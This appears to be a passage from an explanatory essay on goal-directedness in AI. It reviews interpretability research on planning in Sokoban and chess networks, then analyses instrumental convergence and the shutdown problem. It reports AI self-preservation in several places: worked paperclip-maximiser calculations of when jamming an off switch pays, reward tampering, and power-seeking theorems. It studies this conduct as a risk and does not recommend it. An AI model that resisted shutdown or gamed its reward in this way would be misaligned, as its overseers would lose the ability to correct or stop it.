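Shah thinks that searching for high-scoring actions is neither necessary nor always sufficient for goal-directed behaviour. It isn't necessary, in Shah's view, because many people are goal-directed even though their brains contain no built-in goal that they use to choose actions. Whether their brains lack such a goal depends on how explicit a representation has to be. Search isn't always sufficient because a program could search through its actions for one whose name begins with "A" without being goal-directed. A commenter on Shah's post suggests excluding scores that depend on the names a system happens to use. That would rule out this example, but to tell whether a system is goal-directed, we would then need to know something about its objective as well as whether it searches.

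A goal can also belong to a combination of parts. Some systems trained by trial and error contain an "actor", which chooses actions, and a "critic", which estimates how much reward each action will bring. The actor follows the critic's estimates, and the critic is trained only to make those estimates accurate. Together the two parts steer towards reward, but Kenton and colleagues point out that someone who treated the critic as the only agent would conclude that the system wasn't trying to affect the world at all.

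### Plans inside a puzzle-solving network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible to finish. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues trained networks to play it by trial and error. The networks had no built-in model of how moves change the board, yet they played as though they were planning, and they solved more levels when given extra time to compute.

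Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a network of this type. They counted the network as planning if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. To find the plans, they used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a fact from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the network would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Another predicted whether the player would step onto the square, and from which side.

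A probe might compute such answers directly from the layout of the board, so the researchers trained other probes on the board alone. These did far worse. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. In some examples, the network seemed to plan a short route, detect that it was blocked and switch to a longer one. When the researchers made the network stand still for five steps before playing, the routes became more accurate.

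The strongest evidence comes from changing the network's plans. The researchers designed levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, then edited the network's activity to represent a plan to avoid the short route and start along the long one. When they edited the last of the network's three layers, it solved the level by the long route 98.8% of the time. A similar edit to the route of a box worked 80.6% of the time. Random edits of similar size worked 27.8% of the time for the player's route and 4.1% for the box's. During training, the network also began to benefit from extra thinking time at about the same point as it developed clear representations of the routes.

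Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, had already found a plan in a similar network that predicted its moves about 50 steps ahead. The network sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute, and they showed that training encouraged this circling.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by an overlapping team, explains much of how that network makes its plans. The network contains 96 "channels", each a grid of numbers laid over the board. In some channels, a high number on a square means that the network intends to push a box on that square to the right. Other channels cover the other directions. The team identified 59 channels that store parts of a route. Erasing what these channels had carried over from the previous step reduced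 the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37.

The connections between channels shift activity one square in the direction of a push, so they are a partial model of what a push does. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and cancel it. If two routes for the same box compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. The team used this understanding to improve the network, which had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. When they made the connections that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, the network solved a 40 × 40 level.

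The team also argued that probes find "a predictive, not causal representation", because they partly rely on channels that only correlate with the plan. That claim seems too strong for the routes of boxes, where edits based on a probe changed the network's next move as intended 82.5% of the time, and edits to the channels did so 86.3% of the time. The choice of method made a large difference for the player's own route, where the figures were 20.7% and 53.2%.

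Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser. They compare the numbers in its channels to a value function, which estimates how good each action is. Training deducted 0.1 points for every step, so shorter solutions earned more, but the numbers differ from this design objective because they don't depend on the length of a route. The network still tends to choose short routes, because routes grow a few squares at a time and a short one usually connects first. Like the chess program's preference for bringing its queen out early, this preference is predictable, but no single part of the system represents it. The team used their knowledge of the mechanism to make the network choose the longer of two routes.

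The network nearly meets the definition based on search, but it probably fails the causal test. Its model of pushing is built into its connections, which no longer change. If pushing a box to the right began to move it to the left, the network would presumably keep making the same plans.

### A language model in a grid world

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combines tests of behaviour with probes of GPT-OSS-20B, a language model OpenAI released in 2025. The model received a walled grid as text, with one letter marking its position and another marking the goal, and chose one step at a time. The grids ranged in size from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 and in layout from open floors to mazes.

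In one set of grids, 97.3% of the model's moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. We would expect this if the model was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout.

The researchers then added a key. In one version, the model needed the key to open a door blocking the way to the goal. In another, there was a key but no door. In a third, the key lay on one of two equally short routes.

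| Grid | Reached the goal | Collected the key |
|---|---|---|
| Key needed to open a door | 100% | 100% |
| Key but no door | 98.9% | 17% |
| Two equal routes, key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| The same two routes, no key | 75.5% | – |

When the key was useless, 75% of the model's suboptimal moves were towards it. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in its instructions. The instructions may also have contributed, since all three versions explained how keys and doors work and told the model to get the key first if a door blocked its path. Because of this, its perfect score with the door shows that it can carry out an instrumental step, but not that it would have thought of that step itself. The difference in success between the last two rows is about four runs in a hundred, which could easily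 be chance.

To find out what the model represented, the researchers trained probes on its activity just before it began to reason. Given a square's coordinates, a probe predicted whether the square contained a wall, open floor, the goal or the model itself. A nonlinear probe was right about 70% of the time, and 75.7% of the time on 11 × 11 grids, where a linear probe was right only 39.1% of the time. The resulting maps showed walls poorly and often marked several neighbouring squares as the goal, but the squares they marked as most likely to contain the goal and the model were, on average, less than two steps from the correct ones.

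These maps may explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. A person who walks into a dead end because of a bad map is still trying to get somewhere, and the same could be true of the model. But some wrong moves would fit a blurred map by chance, and the real grid predicted the model's moves better overall than the decoded map. The maps did better than the real grid when the researchers allowed for several possible positions of the goal and the model, but every extra position makes it easier for a move to count as correct.

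The maps also can't show whether a model is trying to reach the goal or only represents where it is. The text labels the goal square, so a model asked only to describe the grid might also represent that square's location.

The researchers used another set of probes to predict the model's next ten moves at once. The best probe got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. It predicted sequences of five or more moves better before the reasoning, but even then it got the first five moves right only 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would do so about 0.1% of the time, but that is a weak baseline because a path through a grid often continues in the same direction. Larger probes were not consistently better, which makes it less likely that the probes were solving the mazes themselves. The researchers think reasoning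 shifts the model's activity from the overall layout towards the next step.

Finally, they tested whether changing the model's activity would change its moves. They copied activity into the original run from a run in which the goal or the model was somewhere else. Copying it into any one of three layers never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, but copying it into every layer at once always did. In a separate check where the best move was the same in both runs, copying left the choice unchanged all 144 times.

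The edits to the Sokoban network were much more specific, because changing its plan on only a few squares sent it along a different route. Replacing a language model's activity about the grid in every layer is more like showing it a different grid. Doing so confirms that the model uses information about the grid, as its success in the mazes already suggested, but doesn't identify a representation of the goal that the model uses to choose its moves.

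## What would a paperclip maximiser do, and why?

A paperclip maximiser is an imaginary superintelligent machine whose utility function depends only on how many paperclips exist. If it understood its own situation and could plan far ahead, it would usually have reason to resist shutdown, stop people from changing its goal, and gather as much matter and energy as it could, because each of these would lead to more paperclips. Machines with other utility functions might do none of this. People who agree about what a paperclip maximiser would do still disagree about how many real machines would resemble it.

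### What Bostrom meant by it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the paperclip maximiser to make two points in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). The first was that an artificial mind need not have human motives. It might serve humanity with no desire to rebel, or it might want only to make as many paperclips as possible and resist any attempt to alter that goal. The second was that well-meaning programmers could make a mistake in designing a machine's goals. The resulting machine might turn first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories, without hating anyone or malfunctioning.

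Bostrom drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same reasoning. A machine whose top goal is X has no reason to change that goal to Y, since X would then be less likely to happen. So a superintelligence that starts out friendly should stay friendly. The argument applies only to a machine with a clearly identified top goal. People may not have such a goal, but Bostrom thought the argument was a good reason to build machines that do.

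*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) makes two broader claims. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. This thesis is about what is possible, not what people are likely to build. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals would help with a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

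### From paperclips to self-protection

Suppose the machine is planning for the next century. It has a reason to keep running because it predicts that doing so will lead to more paperclips. It also has a reason to prevent anyone from making it care about staples instead, because it predicts that this change would lead to fewer paperclips. Better reasoning and technology would let it make more paperclips from the same wire, and more wire, energy and computers would let it make more still. Bostrom lists these convergent goals as self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, improving one's intelligence, improving technology, and acquiring resources.

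Survival, keeping the same goals and becoming more intelligent usually help an agent achieve its goals, but each has exceptions. Software that can copy itself may have no reason to preserve a particular copy, as long as something with the same goal carries on. An agent might change its own goals so that others can trust its promises. Greater intelligence is useful only if the benefits outweigh the resources it takes. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

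A surprisingly wide range of goals would give a machine reason to acquire resources. Even a machine whose goals concerned only one small volume of space could use resources from elsewhere to work out better plans for that volume and to defend it. But gathering resources might not be worth the effort for a machine that had no easy way to do it, or whose rivals had already taken everything within reach.

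Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) modelled this mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They divided the universe into regions and added up the utility from each. Suppose a machine cares about what happens in one region but not in another, where people live. It could build solar panels in the people's region that eventually produce more energy than they took to build, and use the surplus in the region it cares about. In the model, extra resources never take options away, so the machine can't do worse by building the panels, and it does better if its best plan needs the energy. Indifference to people is therefore not enough to make it leave them alone. It would trade with them, but only while it gained more from trading than from taking what they had.

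The machine doesn't need a separate desire for any of these things. Omohundro called them "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom found the word misleading, since people file tax returns to avoid trouble, not because they have a drive to file them. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* makes the same point with airline passengers, who buy tickets because they want to go somewhere.

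For a machine to have good reason to prevent its own shutdown, six things must be true:

- Its utility depends on results in the world. The twitching robot, whose utility depends only on its own movements, doesn't need to protect anything else.
- Its world model includes the machine itself and its off switch.
- Its actions can affect the switch or the people who control it.
- It plans far enough ahead to take into account what it would do after the moment when people might switch it off.
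- The expected gain from preventing shutdown is greater than the cost.
- Nothing else in its utility function, such as a dislike of disobeying people, offsets the gain.

A system could pick up similar habits without understanding its situation. In Arbital's example, programmers add computing power to a system during training. If the system then does better, training may reinforce whatever behaviour led to the upgrade.

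### Is the off switch worth disabling?

Suppose a paperclip maximiser has a stock of finished clips and 10,000 still to make. There is a 10% chance that people will switch it off before it makes any of them. It can jam the switch, but this uses up 500 finished clips. Jamming the switch saves 10% of 10,000 clips on average, or 1,000, which is more than the 500 it uses up, so the machine should do it. If it had only 100 clips still to make, jamming the switch would save only 10 on average, so it should leave the switch alone.

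| Clips still to make | Expected change in stock if it leaves the switch alone | Change in stock if it jams the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | +9,000 | +9,500 |
| 5,000 | +4,500 | +4,500 |
| 100 | +90 | −400 |

The loss from shutdown is the resulting reduction in the total number of paperclips. If people would replace the machine with another that made 6,000 of the 10,000 clips, shutdown would reduce the total by only 4,000. Removing a 10% chance of shutdown would then save an expected 400 clips, which would no longer be enough to justify jamming the switch.

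The calculation also assumes that jamming the switch is certain to work. Suppose people switch the machine off immediately if they catch it trying. The machine can expect 9,000 clips if it does nothing, so it would expect to gain from trying only if its chance of success were more than 95%. A machine with a 90% chance would leave the switch alone, at least until it had a better opportunity. So when a machine cooperates because it is too weak to resist, we learn little about what it would do if it were stronger.

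### What if the machine wanted something slightly different?

The most obvious safeguard is a quota. Suppose the machine gets a utility of 1 if at least 32 paperclips exist and 0 if not. Bostrom points out that it may not stop after making 32, because it can never be certain that it has succeeded. If it starts with a 1% probability that it has fallen short, and each recount halves that probability, the first recount raises its expected utility by 0.005, the second by 0.0025, and so on for ever. If its utility function doesn't penalise recounting, it will keep recounting and keep acquiring resources to do so.

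This changes if each recount subtracts even 0.001 from utility. The machine then makes three recounts and stops, because the fourth would gain only 0.000625. Arbital makes a similar exception for machines whose utility function penalises their impact on the world and whose goals need only limited effort in a limited region. Both features are necessary, and people would have to build them in deliberately.

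A short horizon also removes the reason to resist shutdown. A machine that cares only about paperclips made in the next hour gains nothing by preventing a shutdown planned for tonight. Caring gradually less about later clips is not as safe. Suppose all 10,000 clips are a year away, and the machine counts each as 40% of a clip today. Preventing shutdown is then worth only 400 clips, so the machine won't give up 500 clips now to do it. But if it can give up the 500 clips next year instead, that loss shrinks by the same proportion as the benefit, and planning to jam the switch next year looks worthwhile. Bostrom uses this reasoning to argue that steady discounting need not stop a machine from expanding through space.

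A machine that maximises the reading on its own paperclip counter can simply set the counter to the highest possible number, if it can reach it. The philosopher David Thorstad describes a real case of this kind in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering the tomatoes.

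A machine like this no longer needs wire, but it may still resist shutdown. If its utility adds up the readings over time, it has reason to protect the counter and its power supply for as long as possible. Arbital gives the example of a machine whose goal is to keep a single button pressed. It would build a fortress around the button and store energy to maintain it. If only the reading at midnight tonight counts, the machine has no such reason after midnight.

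A programmer might instead try to help the machine by making it value wire as well as paperclips. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how this can go wrong. In a paperclip version of its example, a machine has to hold wire for one step, losing one clip, before it can make 1,000 clips. It must then wait about 100 steps for more wire, so it averages about 10 clips per step. If its utility function mistakenly scores each step of holding wire as 50 clips, the machine gets the highest score by holding the wire for ever and making nothing.

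Programmers could also compensate the machine for shutdown with a bonus in its utility function. If the bonus is 10,000, equal to the clips it would lose, the machine is indifferent to shutdown and won't spend 500 clips to prevent it. A bonus of 8,000 would also work, because the machine would lose only 2,000 from shutdown, and removing a 10% chance of that is worth only 200. But with a bonus of 12,000, the machine would gain 2,000 from shutdown. Raising the chance of shutdown from 10% to 100% would then be worth 1,800, so the machine might spend 500 clips on provoking people to switch it off. Even with a bonus of exactly 10,000, it would have no reason to repair a broken off switch.

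A related approach, which develops Elliott Thornley's idea of using incomplete preferences, trains machines to have no preference between shorter and longer lives. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents in small grid worlds where pressing a button made the game longer. The agents learned to choose almost at random between short and long games and to collect nearly as many coins as they could in either. Thorstad objects that such an agent would press the button only half the time even if pressing it let the agent collect a thousand times as many coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

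### How many goals favour staying on?

If small changes to a utility function can reverse the prediction, it matters how common the dangerous ones are. Alexander Turner and colleagues addressed this in *Optimal policies tend to seek power* (2021), the basis for most of the later theorems on the subject, which Thorstad explains in detail. They define the power of a state as how well a machine in that state could do, on average, across the rewards it might have:

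Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

γ is the discount, or how much each step counts relative to the one before. V* is the total discounted reward from following the best policy from state s. R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the formula subtracts because power concerns the future. The fraction at the front converts the total into an average reward per future step.

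Suppose a machine must either shut down for good or enter room A. From A, it can stay or move to room B, and from B it can stay or move back. We can assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to "off", A and B in six ways. A machine that is off gets the reward for "off" at every step, which averages 2 across the six cases. A machine in A can settle in whichever room has the higher reward, and that reward averages about 2.67, so A has more power than "off".

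The theorem applies when the options in one state include a copy of the options in another. For example, a machine that has been shut down can only stay off for ever. If we swap the names "off" and "A", this becomes staying in A for ever, which is one of the options a machine has in A. Turner and colleagues prove that the state with more options then has at least as much power in most cases. More exactly, whatever rewards we start with, at least as many rearrangements of them give that state more power as give it less.

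They also prove that if two actions lead to separate parts of the environment, and one part includes a copy of the other's options, then entering the larger part is best for at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as entering the smaller one. In the example, if each step counts for more than half as much as the one before, shutting down is best in only two of the six cases, when "off" has the highest reward. With nine connected rooms and a machine that counts each step almost as much as the one before, shutting down would be best in only one case in ten.

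This theorem is about the best policies for rearranged rewards, not about the rewards that training produces. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but don't prove, that the best policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

### Random desires don't generally favour survival

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested the convergence thesis by supposing that a superintelligence's desires are random. Each possible world gets a random score for how much the machine wants it. Every world has the same expected score, high and low scores are equally likely, and each score is independent of the others.

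If a machine's desires are random, then in a single choice it is equally likely to prefer either of any two actions, including survival and shutdown. Gallow concludes that we should not expect random desires to favour survival, greater intelligence, new technology or more resources with better than even odds, but does find three biases.

When there are at least three options, the machine is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. The value of an uncertain option is an average of several random scores, and averages tend to be moderate, so it is less likely to be the highest. In one illustration with three options, the machine chooses the one that leaves least to chance with a probability of about 38%, the next with about 33%, and the one that leaves most to chance with about 29%. This tendency doesn't clearly favour survival, since the future may be less predictable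 with a disruptive superintelligence in it.

The machine also tends to keep its desires. Suppose it can keep them and choose between A and B later, or change them now so that it will choose A. There are three possible outcomes, because A with changed desires is a different outcome from A with the original ones. If the scores for all three come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest. Two of the three require keeping its desires, so the machine keeps them two times out of three.

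Finally, the machine tends to choose actions that lead to more choices. Suppose a different prize is available on each of ten days, and it can take only one. The first day's prize has only a one in ten chance of being its favourite, so it will probably wait. This is much like the effect in Turner and colleagues' theorem, but Gallow argues that it is not a bias towards survival. Suppose the machine can either take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Roulette can lead to many more choices, so a machine with random desires is more likely to play.

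None of this changes the calculation for the paperclip maximiser, whose desires we know. But it does mean that we can't reach similar conclusions about other machines just by saying that their desires could be anything. Gallow accepts that a machine with random desires might be dangerous, but thinks we would need more detail about the decisions it would face to work out how dangerous.

Thorstad raises a different problem for arguments that count options. Suppose we replace "off" with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the machine does harmless things such as counting sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most goals favour going there over staying in the real world. We could then make machines safe just by telling them about Dreamland. A sensible machine would presumably see that all the states in Dreamland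 are much the same. But then the number of states isn't what matters, and "off" being only one state is little evidence that machines will avoid it. This is again the problem of how finely to divide outcomes, and here the choice determines which action "most" goals favour.

### From useful power to catastrophe

Thorstad's main objection is that the argument for catastrophe needs much more than instrumental convergence. Power may help many agents achieve their goals, but it doesn't follow that they will pursue it. Thorstad could use more money, but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Even agents that pursue power may not want enough of it to permanently disempower humanity.

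A machine can be misaligned without being catastrophic, for example if it cares a little too much about people drinking green tea. Thorstad also doubts that capable machines would misunderstand their instructions in the way some stories suggest. When he asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

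Defenders can answer part of this by treating instrumental convergence, as Arbital does, as a claim about most possible goals, by default, and not a forecast of what any laboratory will build. Arbital also accepts that an agent won't choose a useful plan if a better one is available. A $20,000 plane ticket would get you to San Francisco, but you wouldn't buy it if you could get one for $400. Trading with people might produce more paperclips than doing nothing, but in Arbital's example a superintelligence could make 10⁵⁵ paperclips by taking everything within reach. A paperclip maximiser would choose a plan that respects people's property only if that plan did at least as well.

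Gains this large are also harder to offset with a penalty. If a machine counts harming humanity as equivalent to losing a billion paperclips, it won't harm humanity to gain a million paperclips, but it will to gain 10⁵⁵. For the machine to be safe at every scale, either the penalty has to be larger than anything it could gain, or the value it places on paperclips has to level off. Thorstad recognises that a goal could outweigh concern for people like this, but thinks nobody has given a good reason to expect it. The bank example suggests that people may be safer than the machine because few of us value money so much that a large enough sum would outweigh everything else.

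Thorstad's other 2026 paper applies this reasoning to shutdown. Thornley had proved that, under six assumptions, an agent will reliably prevent shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen while it is running to what it expects if someone presses the shutdown button. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has interfered with the button. Thorstad replies that a request to shut down can change the agent's preferences. He gives the example of his dog, which would like to eat something disgusting it has found in the street but prefers to drop it when asked. Similarly, a machine that cares about people could treat an urgent request as evidence that carrying on would cause harm, and might also value complying.

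A paperclip maximiser would respond very differently to the same request to shut down. It would learn only that people were now more likely to switch it off. If being switched off would mean 10,000 fewer clips, and the chance of that rose from 10% to 90%, jamming the switch would save 9,000 clips on average instead of 1,000. So we can't tell whether asking a machine to shut down would help unless we know what it values.

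### Would training make a difference?

Developers don't choose a machine's goals at random. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to account for this by considering all the goals for which a system's behaviour in training would have been optimal. For the CoinRun agent, which trained on levels with the coin always at the end, these include both reaching the coin and reaching the end. They assume that the system learns one of these goals and that each is equally likely.

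The system then meets a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on, and none of the states it can reach from there appeared in training. Suppose it has learned a goal that makes shutdown the best choice. If we swap the rewards for shutdown and for a state the system could visit repeatedly, we get another goal that fits the training equally well but makes shutdown a worse choice. If there are n such states, each goal that makes shutdown best has n counterparts that don't. Avoiding shutdown is therefore the better choice under at least n ÷ (n + 1) of the possible goals, or 90% if n is 9. The proof also requires that rewards are never negative and that the system gives enough weight to future rewards.

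Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these goals are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal would not steal an unattended albino snake, even if they had never seen one. Systems also learn general features of situations, such as what counts as theft, and apply them to new cases. Adding bad options, such as using the snake to frighten children, doesn't make good behaviour much less likely. He agrees that training may include too few shutdown requests, but says this is a separate argument, which the theorem doesn't support.

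He is right about that assumption, and CoinRun is evidence against it. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally kept running to the end of the level and didn't start pursuing some arbitrary new goal. That was still the wrong goal, but training with the coin sometimes elsewhere helped to correct it. The equivalent for shutdown would be to include situations in training where obeying a request to stop conflicts with finishing the task, and then to test the system on requests unlike any it has seen.

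## Does a chess program want to win, and would it resist being switched off?

A chess program predicts where its moves will lead and scores the results, so during a game we can predict its play well by assuming that it wants to win. But no ordinary chess program would resist being switched off. Its model of the world contains only chess positions, its only actions are chess moves, and its scores don't depend on any later game. People disagree about which of these limits makes it harmless, and the answer affects what we should expect from AI systems that have only some of them.

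### How a program chooses a move

Chess programs, or engines, traditionally use a procedure called minimax. The program lists its possible moves, the opponent's possible replies, its own replies to those, and so on until time runs out. It scores the final positions and assumes that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program. For example, a score of +1 might mean that the program is ahead by the equivalent of one pawn.

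| Program's move | Score after reply 1 | Score after reply 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the knight | +0.5 | +2 | +0.5 |
| Capture a pawn | −4 | +1 | −4 |
| Castle | 0 | +0.3 | 0 |

The program moves the knight, which guarantees at least +0.5. It can find this move without scoring all six positions. After evaluating the knight move, it scores the first reply to the pawn capture and gets −4. The opponent could always choose that reply, so the capture must be worse than the knight move, and the program skips the second reply. It skips the second reply to castling for the same reason. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, leads to the same move as full minimax. The number of positions skipped depends on the order in which the program evaluates its moves. If it had started with castling, it would have had to score five positions instead of four.

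Most lines of play that a chess program searches stop before the game ends, so the program needs an evaluation function, which estimates how good an unfinished position is. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the function used in the 2016 version of Stockfish, a leading open-source engine. It added up weighted features such as material, the mobility of the pieces and the safety of the king. A sum like this is misleading in the middle of an exchange. If the search stops just after the program's queen takes a defended pawn, the program appears to be a pawn ahead when it is about to lose its queen. Stockfish therefore follows captures until the position is quiet before evaluating it.

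Stockfish has since replaced the hand-made sum with a small neural network. According to *Chess AI* (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2021), Stockfish's developers trained the network to predict the score the old function would give after a moderately deep search.

### AlphaZero's search

AlphaZero, built by Silver and colleagues at DeepMind, learned chess from only the rules and 44 million games against itself. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move, which shows how promising the move looks, and a value between −1 and +1, which estimates the result of the game.

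The program then runs many simulations, each of which follows one path through the possible continuations. At each position s, the simulation takes the move a with the highest total of

Q(s, a) + C × P(s, a) × √N(s) ÷ (1 + N(s, a)).

Q is the average value that earlier simulations found after this move, and P is the probability the network gives it. N(s) is the number of earlier simulations that chose a move from this position, and N(s, a) is the number that chose this particular move. C controls how much the program explores. *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (2025) describes the formula as balancing moves with high estimated values against moves that the network favours but the search has seldom tried.

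Suppose a position has two legal moves, the program has run 100 simulations from it, and C is 1.

| Move | Average value Q | Probability P | Simulations so far | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet move | 0.30 | 0.8 | 91 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Sacrifice | 0.20 | 0.2 | 9 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The next simulation tries the sacrifice, even though its average is lower. If the result is poor, the sacrifice's average and bonus both fall, and the program returns to the quiet move. When the search ends, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

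This makes the search very selective. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, yet it won 28 of their 100 games and drew the other 72.

Selective search can also miss a winning move. Maharaj and colleagues tested two engines, including Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's design, on a corrected version of Plaskett's puzzle, a famous composed position in which White can force checkmate in 15 moves. Leela's network gave the winning first move a probability of 7.4% and a tempting knight capture 15.8%. Leela spent 92.5% of its search on the capture and didn't find the checkmate after searching 60 million positions. When the researchers gave it the first move, it found the rest after searching 5.5 million.

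### Where is the objective?

During training, AlphaZero scores each finished game as z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

along with a small penalty for large weights. Here v is the value that the network predicted, p(a) is its probability for a move, and π(a) is the share of simulations in which the search chose that move. If the network predicted 0.2 for a position and the program went on to win, the first term is 0.8², or 0.64, and training pushes the prediction up. The second term pulls the network's probabilities towards the choices that the search made. The design objective is therefore the result of the game.

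The finished program has an internal objective as well as a design objective, because it scores simulated games and uses the scores to help choose its moves. When a simulation reaches checkmate, the program applies the rules and scores it just as it did in training. When a simulation stops earlier, the program uses the network's estimate of that score. It does this even though it gets no reward for winning, which the forum post *Chess bots do not have goals* gives as one reason to doubt that such a program is trying to win.

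On this scale, a draw is halfway between a win and a loss, so a risky line scores higher on average than a certain draw whenever it is more likely to win than to lose. A win in 20 moves scores the same as a win in 80, so once the program is sure to win, winning sooner doesn't raise its score.

Stockfish's objective is more mixed. It will give up any amount of material for a checkmate it has found, but otherwise it chooses moves by evaluating the position. To solve Plaskett's puzzle, White must give up a knight. Stockfish searches such moves late and less deeply because the alternatives leave White with more material. On an ordinary processor, it took 24 minutes to find the checkmate. It scored the other moves as leaving Black about three pawns ahead.

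### Does the network look ahead on its own?

AlphaZero's search looks ahead because programmers wrote it that way. The network could have learned something simpler, such as which moves tend to be good in similar-looking positions. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* by studying Leela's network without its search. The network alone reaches a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

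The researchers collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network could solve but a weaker version could not. In one example, White moves a knight to the square g6, Black must capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, it should use information about h4 when it chooses the knight move.

The network has a separate set of numbers for each square of the board, so the researchers could change its activity at one square at a time. They ran the network on a slightly altered position and copied its activity at a single square into the original run. Doing this at the square where the player's second move would land, such as h4, greatly weakened the network's preference for the right first move. In one layer, the average effect was enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. Changing the activity at most other squares had much less effect.

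They also found a component that often passes information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind, was enough to lower a probability from 50% to 18% or less. They then trained a probe to read the square of the later move from the network's activity. It was right 92% of the time, against 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

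Jenner and colleagues chose positions where looking ahead was especially useful and studied only one line of play in each, so they didn't test whether the network compares several lines, as a search does. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that it does. In puzzles with two good continuations, disrupting the squares involved in one often led the network to choose the other. Cruz also found information in the network about moves as far ahead as the seventh, counting both players' moves, although the probes predicted the seventh poorly. Later moves affected the network's choice much more in some types of position than in others.

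Even when the network finds a win, it may not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the right move and the final layer replaced it with a wrong one. Almost half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. Most required a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead.

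The look-ahead mechanism still worked in these positions, but later layers increasingly favoured safe moves. When the researchers weakened the influence of the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong. Preferring safe moves is sensible in most games, and the network seems to have carried this preference over to rare positions where it is a mistake.

Sandmann and colleagues also checked whether the training objective was at fault. They ran the search that produces the network's training targets, and it put an average of 93.1% of its simulations on the right move. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have had to learn the solution.

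The network also outputs an estimate of the result. In 97% of these puzzles, that estimate gave a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network chose. With enough search, the full engine uses these estimates to find the right move. "It wants to win" is therefore a better description of the whole engine than of the part of the network that proposes moves.

### Would the engine protect itself?

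Omohundro expected the chess robot in the 2008 lecture to resist being unplugged, unless its designers were very careful, because it can't play chess when it is turned off. Omohundro's 2016 post *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* condenses the argument, using the example of a robot whose goal is to play good chess. Omohundro wrote in the post that a nine-year-old nephew had no trouble understanding the argument, and that audience members at earlier lectures had stood up and screamed objections.

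The argument is sound if the robot meets the conditions for self-protection that apply to a paperclip maximiser. We can check them one at a time for a real chess engine.

The first is a world model that includes the machine and its switch. AlphaZero's network receives the positions of the pieces over the last eight half-moves, whose turn it is, which castling moves are still allowed, and some counts, such as how often a position has occurred. The search uses the rules of chess to work out exactly how each move changes the board. None of this represents the computer that runs the program. Every position in the search is a chess position, so the search never compares being on with being off.

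The engine also needs some way to affect the switch. AlphaZero's output covers 4,672 possible moves, and the program sets the probability of any illegal move to zero. A programmer could connect the engine to a robot arm, but the engine would still choose only among chess moves, and other software would turn each choice into an arm movement.

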